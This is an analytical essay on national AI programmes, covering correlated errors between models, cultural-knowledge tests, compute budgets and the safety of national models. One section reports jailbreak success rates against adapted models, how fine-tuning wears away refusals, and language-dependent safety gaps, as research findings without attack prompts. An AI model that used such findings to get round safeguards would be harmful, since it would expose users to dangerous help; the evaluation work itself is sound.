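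Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, which could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by technology companies or single states. Partners in the project could check each other, but countries outside it would face one very strong supplier, which would strengthen the case for their own programmes. Restraint can also favour the powerful. Fudenberg and Koh note critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

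A monopolist's mistakes also go unchecked. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting one member of a group, such as the tallest, decide for everyone removes the unilateralist's curse but does not correct the decider's own biases and errors. In AI, a second developer might notice a flaw that the first has missed, or show that a safeguard the first calls impractical works well. Under the product formula, three developers that each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of 3.0 percent. As a rough guide, then, merging them would increase that risk only if working without rivals about tripled the remaining developer's risk, and the merged project would hold all of the power in either case.

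## Measurements of how alike models from different developers are

Whether another developer adds resilience depends on how often AI models fail together, a figure that cannot be derived from formal models. For errors, researchers can measure it by giving many AI models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. None of the main studies treats national models as a group, though several include France's Mistral. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about premise D2, that national models fail independently of foreign ones.

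### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers recorded on two public leaderboards, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions from the company Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On Hugging Face the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

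Matching more often than chance is weak evidence that two models are alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even two strangers would often choose the same ones. Comparing which pairs match most is more informative. On Hugging Face, two otherwise average models from different companies and with different architectures (network designs) matched about 40 percent of the time. Sharing a company added 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures.

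Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If two unrelated models are each right 90 percent of the time, they will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

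Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so κ is zero when models agree no more than that. The measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, not only its top choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

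If that pattern holds for national models, D2 conflicts with D3, the premise that these models can replace foreign ones. A model good enough to replace a leading American one would probably share more of its errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among models used to judge which of two answers is better. It measures the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide completely. The average was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The open-weight judges were less accurate, and mixing the two groups did not always produce the best majority vote.

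Goel and colleagues found that models used to grade other models favour those whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a more capable Llama model 67 percent. A testing body that uses models as graders would therefore benefit from having a few dissimilar ones to choose from.

### How many independent models they are worth

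Survey statistics offers a way to express correlation as a number of models. Suppose that each model's error has variance v and that every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ. The average error of n models then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If the models were independent, it would take n_eff of them to bring the variance to the same level, v/n_eff. Setting the two expressions equal gives

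n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. A thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7, because the effective number of independent models (n_eff) can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, adding a second model raises n_eff from 1 to 1.4, while adding a tenth raises it by 0.03.

The measured correlation between models' errors varies by task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so people also share errors,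 but less than the models do. The test counted the answer most of 100 annotators chose as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.59 for rough numerical estimates. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found correlations of 0.46 between models of different families on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The table applies the formula to ten models at each level of correlation.

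| Task | Models compared | Error correlation | Ten such models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 3 leading American models | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 15 small models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| General knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | 15 models from 9 families | 0.38–0.46 | 1.9–2.3 |
| Choosing the better answer | Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Relations between sentences | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |

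Averages can also hide large differences between pairs. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, was 0.12. The test is small, but this result goes against the finding that better models make more similar errors.

The effective number is only a statistical analogy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only if every pair of models has the same correlation. The formula also describes the average of many answers, whereas a ministry normally uses one model and turns to another if the first fails. A more useful figure for the ministry is how often the backup is wrong when the first model is. If each model is wrong on a fraction e of questions and their errors have correlation ρ, that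 rate is e + ρ(1 − e). With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, the backup is wrong on 52 percent of the questions that the first model gets wrong, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent. The backup would still correct nearly half of the first model's mistakes if someone noticed them.

The value of n_eff also does not determine how much a majority vote improves accuracy. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a group in which, with a fixed probability, all members copy the same answer, and otherwise they all answer independently. The group's n_eff has a ceiling, but its vote can keep becoming more sensitive to the evidence as the group grows, because each extra member adds an independent answer when nobody copies.

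Average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once, which matters most for resilience. Chen gave 67 models from 21 families 330 mathematics problems, and all of the models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted just over 2 percent. Seventeen is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. All of these studies also measure ordinary mistakes on tests, so they provide little evidence about whether two developers' models would share a security hole.

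### Open-ended writing

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests from real users that had no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They measured how similar the replies were with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Among the 25 models in the main comparison, the average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. China's DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model, also Chinese, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so sharing a nationality made almost no difference in this case.

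*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues compared these replies only with replies to unrelated requests, which score near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. For example, a reply comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief would still score as similar. Jiang and colleagues' reply pairs did pass 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. But that figure comes from repeated replies by the same model, so it is weak evidence about models from different developers.

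Schaeffer and colleagues also had no human baseline. They found that about 80 percent of their models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human replies but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies. The evidence that developers' models are alike is therefore much stronger for factual questions than for open-ended writing.

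### Where the likeness comes from

A shared base model is the most obvious cause of matching errors. On Helm, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so 99.9 percent of the time, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. A government that doubts whether a contractor's model is home-grown could run the same comparison.

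National models include adaptations of American base models, such as Thailand's Typhoon, and models trained from scratch, such as Falcon. Bondarenko and colleagues found both approaches in a survey of more than 18 large regions with about 85 percent of the world's population, but the share of national models derived from foreign models remains uncertain.

Training a model from scratch probably reduces its likeness to other models less than one might expect. Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on the standard tests, and almost no gap on the harder one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. These comparisons may understate the effect of direct descent, because a company can train several models separately and two models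 can share an architecture without sharing parameters. Even so, most of the measured likeness is also found between models with no known common parent.

Jiang and colleagues suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test. Developers everywhere collect much of the same public web, so their training data overlaps, and they may also train on text written by other companies' models. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend towards shared mistakes. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning contributes to it.

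All of these causes can affect a national developer. If it lacks text in its own language, it may train its model on translated English or on text generated by a foreign model, and so reproduce foreign mistakes in a model it has trained itself. Using original local text is probably its best way to make its model's errors different from those of other models. Existing studies cannot show how well this works because they rely mainly on English-language tests, while a Thai model is most likely to differ from GPT-4o on questions about Thailand.

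### Which differences matter

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety should treat the loss of diversity as a central problem. The paper defines the diversity of a group as, roughly, the average rarity of its members. A piece of text is rare if a model seldom produces it or anything similar. What counts as similar depends on the purpose, since a model can vary its vocabulary while repeating one idea. Rios-Sialer therefore proposes that users and affected communities specify which differences count. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt didn't specify the nurse's gender, the nurse was usually a woman in a heterosexual relationship.

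Rios-Sialer most values differences at the margins: minority perspectives, unusual knowledge and rare events with large consequences. By this standard, a tenth English-centred assistant adds almost no diversity, whoever owns it, while a model that writes good Cornish adds some even if it makes the same algebra errors as GPT-4o. A national model could also reduce diversity within its own country if it gave everyone the majority's version of the national culture.

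Rios-Sialer adds that the fine-tuning meant to make models safe also narrows the range of what they produce. Common safety standards might therefore make models more alike, a drawback that critics of national programmes seldom consider. The drawback is small if the standard covers only help with dangerous tasks, such as making a nerve agent, where varied answers aren't needed, but larger if safety training also shapes how models discuss religion or politics.

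Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows that having more models does not by itself protect individuals from being rejected everywhere. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs liked them better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

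Models that make the same errors can still differ in ownership, hosting and values. Ukraine's model, for example, is subject to Ukrainian law even where it repeats Gemma's mistakes. Bondarenko and colleagues report that the founder of the institute behind Bulgaria's BgGPT promotes it as a way to keep data storage and processing in the country. Two models that fail the same algebra problem may also express different values, for example in their accounts of a border dispute.

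This reply is sound, but it supports cheap programmes better than expensive ones. A government can get most of the legal independence by downloading a foreign open-weight model and running it on its own servers. Adapting the model adds local language and some choice over values. Training from scratch adds protection if foreign developers stop publishing new models, and may make the model's errors somewhat more independent of other models' errors. Legal independence also creates work. If Google finds a flaw in Gemma, it can publish a corrected version, but the Ukrainian team will have to repair its own model.

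## Tests of national models: cultural fit and safety

Researchers can test premise D4, that national models serve local users better, by questioning models about a country in its own language. Chae and colleagues did this with ten models in six languages, and tried to jailbreak eight of the models. Their paper appeared in October 2025, but they ran the main experiments before December 2024, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced.

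### Knowledge of the home country

Chae and colleagues collected 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian, with 100 to 227 in each language. The questions came from naturalisation tests, school and civil service exams, and online quizzes. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of the Joseon dynasty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

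| Language | GPT-4o | National models | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 87.6 | HyperClovaX 71.7; Exaone3-7.8B 44.8 | 37.9 |
| Thai | 72.7 | Typhoon 45.8 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | 95.0 | Nordic-Llama3 61.4 | 62.4 |
| Chinese | 81.7 | Qwen2-72B 85.3; Qwen2-7B 85.3 | 45.9 |
| French | 98.1 | Mistral-123B 95.2; Ministral-8B 86.7 | 81.9 |

Only Alibaba's Qwen models beat GPT-4o on questions for their home country. Typhoon and the Nordic model were at a disadvantage because they have 8 billion parameters each and are probably far smaller than GPT-4o. Llama3-8B, the model both are based on, is a fairer comparison, but neither beat it. Typhoon answered three fewer of the 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama did, and the Nordic model answered one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions correctly. The Nordic model also did worse than Llama in other languages, scoring 22.5 percent in Thai compared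 with Llama's 47.1 percent. It is an odd choice to represent Norway, since a Swedish institute built it for the Nordic languages generally.

Chae and colleagues also checked for a home advantage across all ten models. The models averaged 77.3 percent in their home languages and 65.0 percent in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11 percent of the time). This test is blunt because it ignores how strong each model is overall and how hard each language's questions are. A simple correction predicts each score as follows:

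predicted score = model's average + language's average − overall average

For HyperClovaX in Korean, this gives 68.2 + 49.0 − 67.0, or about 50 percent, but the model scored 71.7. Seven of the eight national models scored above their predictions on their own country's test and Mistral-123B matched its own, for an average advantage of 11 points. Part of that average is spurious, because the Nordic model looks specialised in Norwegian mainly because it became worse at everything else. Even so, most national models did better on their own countries than their general ability would suggest. They still trailed GPT-4o because it was much stronger overall.

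The Korean developer Upstage has since reported much better results. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its new model averaged 85.4 on nine Korean tests, compared with 84.9 for China's DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 69.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Upstage ran all the tests itself, wrote three of the nine, and compared its model with small, fast American models instead of the best available. On the six public tests alone, its lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrinks from 4.6 points to about 1.

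About two thirds of that 4.6-point lead comes from one of Upstage's own tests, a set of 170 office tasks from 58 occupations. One task, for example, is to screen dozens of transactions against four money-laundering rules and then write a report for the regulator. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini 59.4. These tasks are closer to what a bank or ministry needs than questions about Joseon festivals, so independent confirmation of the result would be good evidence for D4. But DeepSeek's two models scored 85.0 and 86.9 on the same tasks, so a Chinese company reached about the same level in Korean office work without a Korean national programme.

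Foreign models vary widely in how well they answer questions about Korea. Upstage measured scores of 89.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 53.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLIcK, a public set of questions on Korean language and culture. Chae and colleagues took their Korean questions from the same set. A government that tested only one of these models could reach the wrong conclusion about whether it needed its own model.

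High scores on such tests may also reveal little about usefulness. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, including CLIcK, with GPT-5.4 as the main labeller. It classed 61 percent as needing only recall of a fact or rule. It then tested models from the three teams left in South Korea's competition on the questions: LG's K-EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and the first Solar Open. The models were right 88.5 percent of the time when a question made it obvious how the relevant knowledge applied. Accuracy was 60 percent when two or more rules competed and the model had to decide which one governed the case, as would often happen in a benefits office.

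The usefulness of a cultural test also depends on which facts it covers. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) examines how researchers design these tests and whether the results distinguish between models. Its experiment includes models with and without fine-tuning for the culture being tested. If every model can already answer questions about a country's famous paintings correctly, those questions cannot show what the fine-tuning added.

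### Judgements by native speakers

Exams miss much of cultural fit, such as tone and manners, so Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to score anonymous replies from 1 to 5. The replies answered everyday questions, for example what to wear to a Korean wedding or whether to smile at a stranger on a Norwegian bus. In a second task, the models continued passages from well-known novels, including Knut Hamsun's *Hunger*.

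GPT-4o again did well. On the everyday questions, it scored 4.8 for cultural alignment in Korean to HyperClovaX's 4.3, 4.0 in Thai to Typhoon's 3.0, and 5.0 in Norwegian to the Nordic model's 1.8. HyperClovaX beat it on the Korean story, 4.7 to 4.3. Among the small models, Exaone scored 4.0 in Korean and Llama3-8B scored 2.3, which suggests that training on Korean helped a lot at that size.

Typhoon's Thai was far more fluent than Llama's, scoring 3.0 compared with 1.0, but its cultural alignment score was slightly lower, at 3.0 compared with 3.5. Together with the exam results, this suggests that the extra training taught Typhoon to write Thai without teaching it much about Thailand.

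These scores are rough because each country had only two or three raters. The half-point Thai alignment gap, for example, rests on the opinions of two people. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.51 for the everyday questions and from 0.22 to 0.53 for the stories, depending on the criterion and on how heavily the measure penalised large disagreements. The raters' comments are more concrete, and they show that Korean training did not prevent a basic mistake about Korea. Both HyperClovaX and Exaone wrongly advised guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress.

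Upstage's more recent comparison favours its national model. In a blind test on 835 turns of Korean conversation, raters preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6 percent. The widest margins were for alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this to questions whose right answer depends on Korean norms, such as which side of a contested issue deserves a hearing or which requests count as harmful. The two models were almost level on factual tests, so the advantage of a national model may lie more in judgement than in knowledge. However, Upstage has an interest in this conclusion, and it compared Solar with only one model, from China. The result might differ with an American model.

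### Safeguards in national models

Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests for the jailbreak test, on topics such as crime, abuse and self-harm, and inserted each into 75 ready-made jailbreak prompts, giving 750 outputs per model. The attack succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Llama3-8B, 34.0 percent against Typhoon and 70.8 percent against the Nordic model. The last two rates are 2.2 and 4.5 times Llama's, although a caption in the paper describes both as two to three times. Success rates across all the smaller domestic models ranged from 32 to 74 percent.

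Small size does not explain the difference. The attack succeeded about equally often against Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and more often against Alibaba's large model than its small one. The developer's safety training probably mattered more.

The result only partly supports F2, the premise that new developers do less on safety than established ones. Chae and colleagues did not report jailbreak results for GPT-4o or HyperClovaX, so Meta is the only American developer in the comparison and the strongest Korean model is missing. They used a single method of attack, and the 750 outputs per model come from only ten requests. The sample requests in the paper are in English, so they provide little evidence of how Typhoon behaves in Thai.

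An adapted model can end up with weaker safeguards than its parent in two ways. The first is that further training wears them away. Suppose a team takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains it on Thai text. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log P(next token | preceding text; θ)

where the sum runs over the Thai data. Nothing in this formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse. If a change to the parameters improves the Thai and happens to weaken refusals, training will not reverse it. The problem gets worse if the new data consist of requests followed by helpful answers, because the model then learns to comply. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues from 2023, which found that fine-tuning improves performance but increases risk.

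The damage can extend to subjects absent from the new data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others, which suggests that refusals depend largely on a shared mechanism. If training on Thai recipes and news disturbs that mechanism, the model may become more likely to help with both fraud and weapons.

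Second, a team may start from a base model with no safety training and then add too little of its own. The Nordic model produced harmful output for five of the ten requests even without a jailbreak, whereas Llama3-8B produced none. Either process could explain that result. The remedy differs, because a team in the first situation has to preserve existing safeguards, while a team in the second has to build them.

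A team can preserve refusals by mixing safety examples into the new data, so that training minimises L(Thai) + λL(safety). A larger λ preserves refusals better but limits improvement in Thai. Upstage used a more elaborate method for Solar Open 2. It trained twelve specialist models, including one for safety and one for abstention (declining to answer), then trained a single model to imitate the appropriate specialist on each prompt. National developers can therefore train safety alongside other skills, though Upstage's blind comparison is weak evidence of how well this worked against deliberate attacks.

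Other Korean developers differ in how much they report. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a safety test by the telecoms company KT, in which its model gave fewer unsafe replies than the similar-sized Llama-3.1-8B. KT also checked for excessive refusals, which matters because a model can score well on safety by refusing almost everything. A Llama model did best in the Seoul study, but KT defined its own risk categories and did not use the same attack, so the two results are compatible.

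SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) groups its evaluation into seven categories, including mathematics, code and Korean but not safety. The company may have tested safety separately. South Korea's competition gave it little reason to feature any results, since safety had no separate weight in the scoring.

All of these newer results come from South Korea, which has unusually strong technology companies. The results are a poor guide to Falcon or Apertus, whose developers have different data, budgets and priorities.

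### Foreign models in smaller languages

A Thai user choosing between Typhoon and an American model needs to know how safe each is in Thai. Tests from 2024 suggested that foreign models became less safe outside English. In *S-Eval* (2024), models were less safe in languages with less available material, although three closed models were fairly consistent across languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a significant safety gap between English and other languages in a ten-language test.

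The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has acknowledged the problem in its own members' work. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) reported that developers rarely do safety training outside English and, when they do, cover only a handful of widely used languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. The report also says it is unclear whether the weaker safety comes from the model or from the separate filters that a developer runs around it, which would need different fixes.

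*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI security institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and had people check the replies. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but always within about 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's replies to jailbreak prompts were acceptable. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

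The joint test provides limited evidence about American frontier models, because Mistral Large comes from the company that France favours and Gemma 2 is an older open-weight model. The institutes also based most results on a single run. The findings are more directly useful to national developers, because Singapore's third SEA-LION is built on Gemma 2 and could inherit its weaknesses in Malay. But the published results do not name the models, so outside developers cannot tell which faults belong to Gemma.

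Zhang and colleagues tested closed models from five families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found a less regular pattern. They collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages and used a statistical model to separate the possible reasons for a failure:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The first bracket measures the model's robustness, with θ for its general level and δ for the adjustment for a given language. The second measures difficulty, with β for the prompt, γ for the language and τ for any extra difficulty from combining the two. The weight α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A high failure rate in Swahili could therefore come from a weak model, a difficult language or a few prompts that work unusually well in Swahili, and a developer would respond differently to each.

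Of 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English. That count overstates how common the pattern is, because the configurations are 16 models at different settings, and Grok and DeepSeek models account for 20 of the 22. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. The Forum cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, which is true of some model families, but others are less safe in English. A government cannot assume that a foreign model is unsafe in its language, so it has to test the particular model.

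Zhang and colleagues suspected that Grok might seem safer in Bengali or Javanese only because it had misunderstood the request, but misunderstanding explained just 2.2 percent of the cases they checked. They also asked every question ten times, and replies were less consistent in languages with less available text. Someone who repeats a harmful request may therefore eventually succeed even when the average failure rate is low.

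Safety differences between languages are harder to interpret when models act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later joint exercise in which the institutes tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One model passed about 46 percent of tasks and the other about 23 percent. The first model was slightly safer overall in English, but the second was not, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. The pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because agents that could not use their tools to complete a harmless task usually counted as failing.

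Both exercises found that AI graders were unreliable substitutes for human judges. In the first, the grader disagreed with human judges on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies and 15.0 percent of Telugu ones, often because a reply began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the second, which tested agents, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The problem affects national and foreign developers equally. A Thai team that saves money by using a foreign model to grade its safety tests may get a good score for replies that a Thai reader would judge unsafe.

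### Whether local knowledge needs a national model

Much local knowledge can reach users without a national model. The AI security institutes contributed native speakers and translations to joint tests of existing models, and any developer can use the tests that are public. Canada's institute noticed that a prompt meant to test copyright violations did not work in Canada, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired there. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation. The Frontier Model Forum describes a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited over 1,000 stereotypes from existing language models in regional languages.

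Local tests matter most where the danger depends on local conditions. The Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker. It recommends that native speakers write such tests, because tests translated from English can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Few people have both the fluency and the expertise in the relevant weapon or cyberattack to do this. A government that assigns its few experts to building a model may have nobody left to test the foreign models its citizens already use.

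Better prompts can also make replies safer. In the 2024 study of ChatGPT, a prompting method cut unsafe replies to non-English requests by 42 percent without any new training. That figure comes from an old model, but trying such a method costs very little compared with a national programme.

The second part of *KLEAR* shows that supplying facts has limits. Kim and colleagues wrote 287 questions that required the same knowledge as existing Korean questions but made it harder to apply. As this became harder, misapplication rose from 37 to 77 percent of the three Korean models' errors, and such errors persisted even when the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge. The questions were difficult by design, since the researchers started from ones that at least two of the Korean models had got wrong. Still, the result suggests that a strong foreign model with a good Korean reference library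 could serve a Korean official better than a weaker model trained on Korean text.

This approach depends on foreign developers supporting the language. Korean has tens of millions of speakers, yet Chae and colleagues found that small models from Meta and Mistral with no training in Korean did very badly in it. Developers have much less commercial reason to support a small language such as Cornish. Even for such a language, a government can often adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, if it can find enough good text. A new base model would need the same text, and probably much more.

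Contested norms are the strongest reason for having a model under national control. A Korean ministry can send DeepSeek examples of what Koreans consider harmful or unfair, but it cannot make DeepSeek train on them. The ministry can train an open-weight copy on those examples itself, but would then need to check, in Korean, that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

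## Compute, money and talent: what national programmes have and what they use up

Training a model near the frontier takes a great deal of compute, and most of the world's compute is in the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, August 2026) puts the two countries' share of the compute behind frontier AI at about 90 percent.

In May 2025, the research institute Epoch AI placed about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Chavez and two colleagues used these estimates in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, though Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* describes the overall distribution as broadly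 representative. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for other countries, compared with 10 percent in the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate was based on known clusters rather than chip shipments, so the difference does not mean that other countries are catching up.

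Governments control only part of that 18 percent, since American cloud companies also own data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of total AI compute rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent.

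Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), and runs on about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier development in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 26 to 36 times as much power as Isambard-AI. In five hours, it could use all 500,000 GPU hours that the British government gave Cosine.

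### Budgets and training costs

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch's estimate that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. They estimate that training programmes for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $500 million in 2026 and costs keep growing at the slower rate, a frontier run will cost $1.2 billion in 2027 and $2.9 billion in 2028. A programme with $52 million could pay for about 10 percent of the 2026 run and less than 2 percent of the 2028 run.

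Most national programmes have budgets of that size or smaller. In the table, the figures for Taiwan, the Netherlands and Singapore are Chavez's from 2024, and the European figure is Dale's. The British figure comes from a website, Sovereign Fields, and is less certain.

| Programme | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | $7.4 million | Adapting Meta's Llama models |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | About $15 million | A Dutch model trained from scratch |
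| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €37.4 million | Open models for all European languages by 2028 |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | $52 million | Several models, some from scratch and some adapted |
| Sovereign AI fund (Britain) | £500 million | A national fund, not a single model |
| Frontier project (South Korea, planned) | $3.5 billion | Competing at the frontier |

The CNAS index grew from 139 projects in April 2026, as Chavez reported in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, to 184 by August. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Elsewhere, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. These sums mix money already spent with signed contracts and announced plans, so they overstate what programmes have in hand. Only 32 percent of the projects involve building or adapting models. Most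 of the others provide data centres, supercomputers or access to them.

### How far behind the frontier

By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 national projects that train models from scratch. CNAS writes in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that all of these models "lag far behind the frontier". About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. CNAS does not give the lag in months, but training costs allow a rough estimate.

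Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a frontier run costs k times what a programme can afford, the programme can match that model after about

lag = 8 × log₂(k) months

If a frontier training run costs $500 million, the lag is 26 months for SEA-LION's budget and 40 months for GPT-NL's. Cheaper hardware would shorten the lag, but these estimates favour the programmes by assuming that each spends its whole budget on one training run and is as skilled as the frontier developer.

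The rule can be badly wrong for a strong team. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. By the rule, Moonshot should have needed 28 months to catch up with GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of capability. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained it on text from other companies' models.

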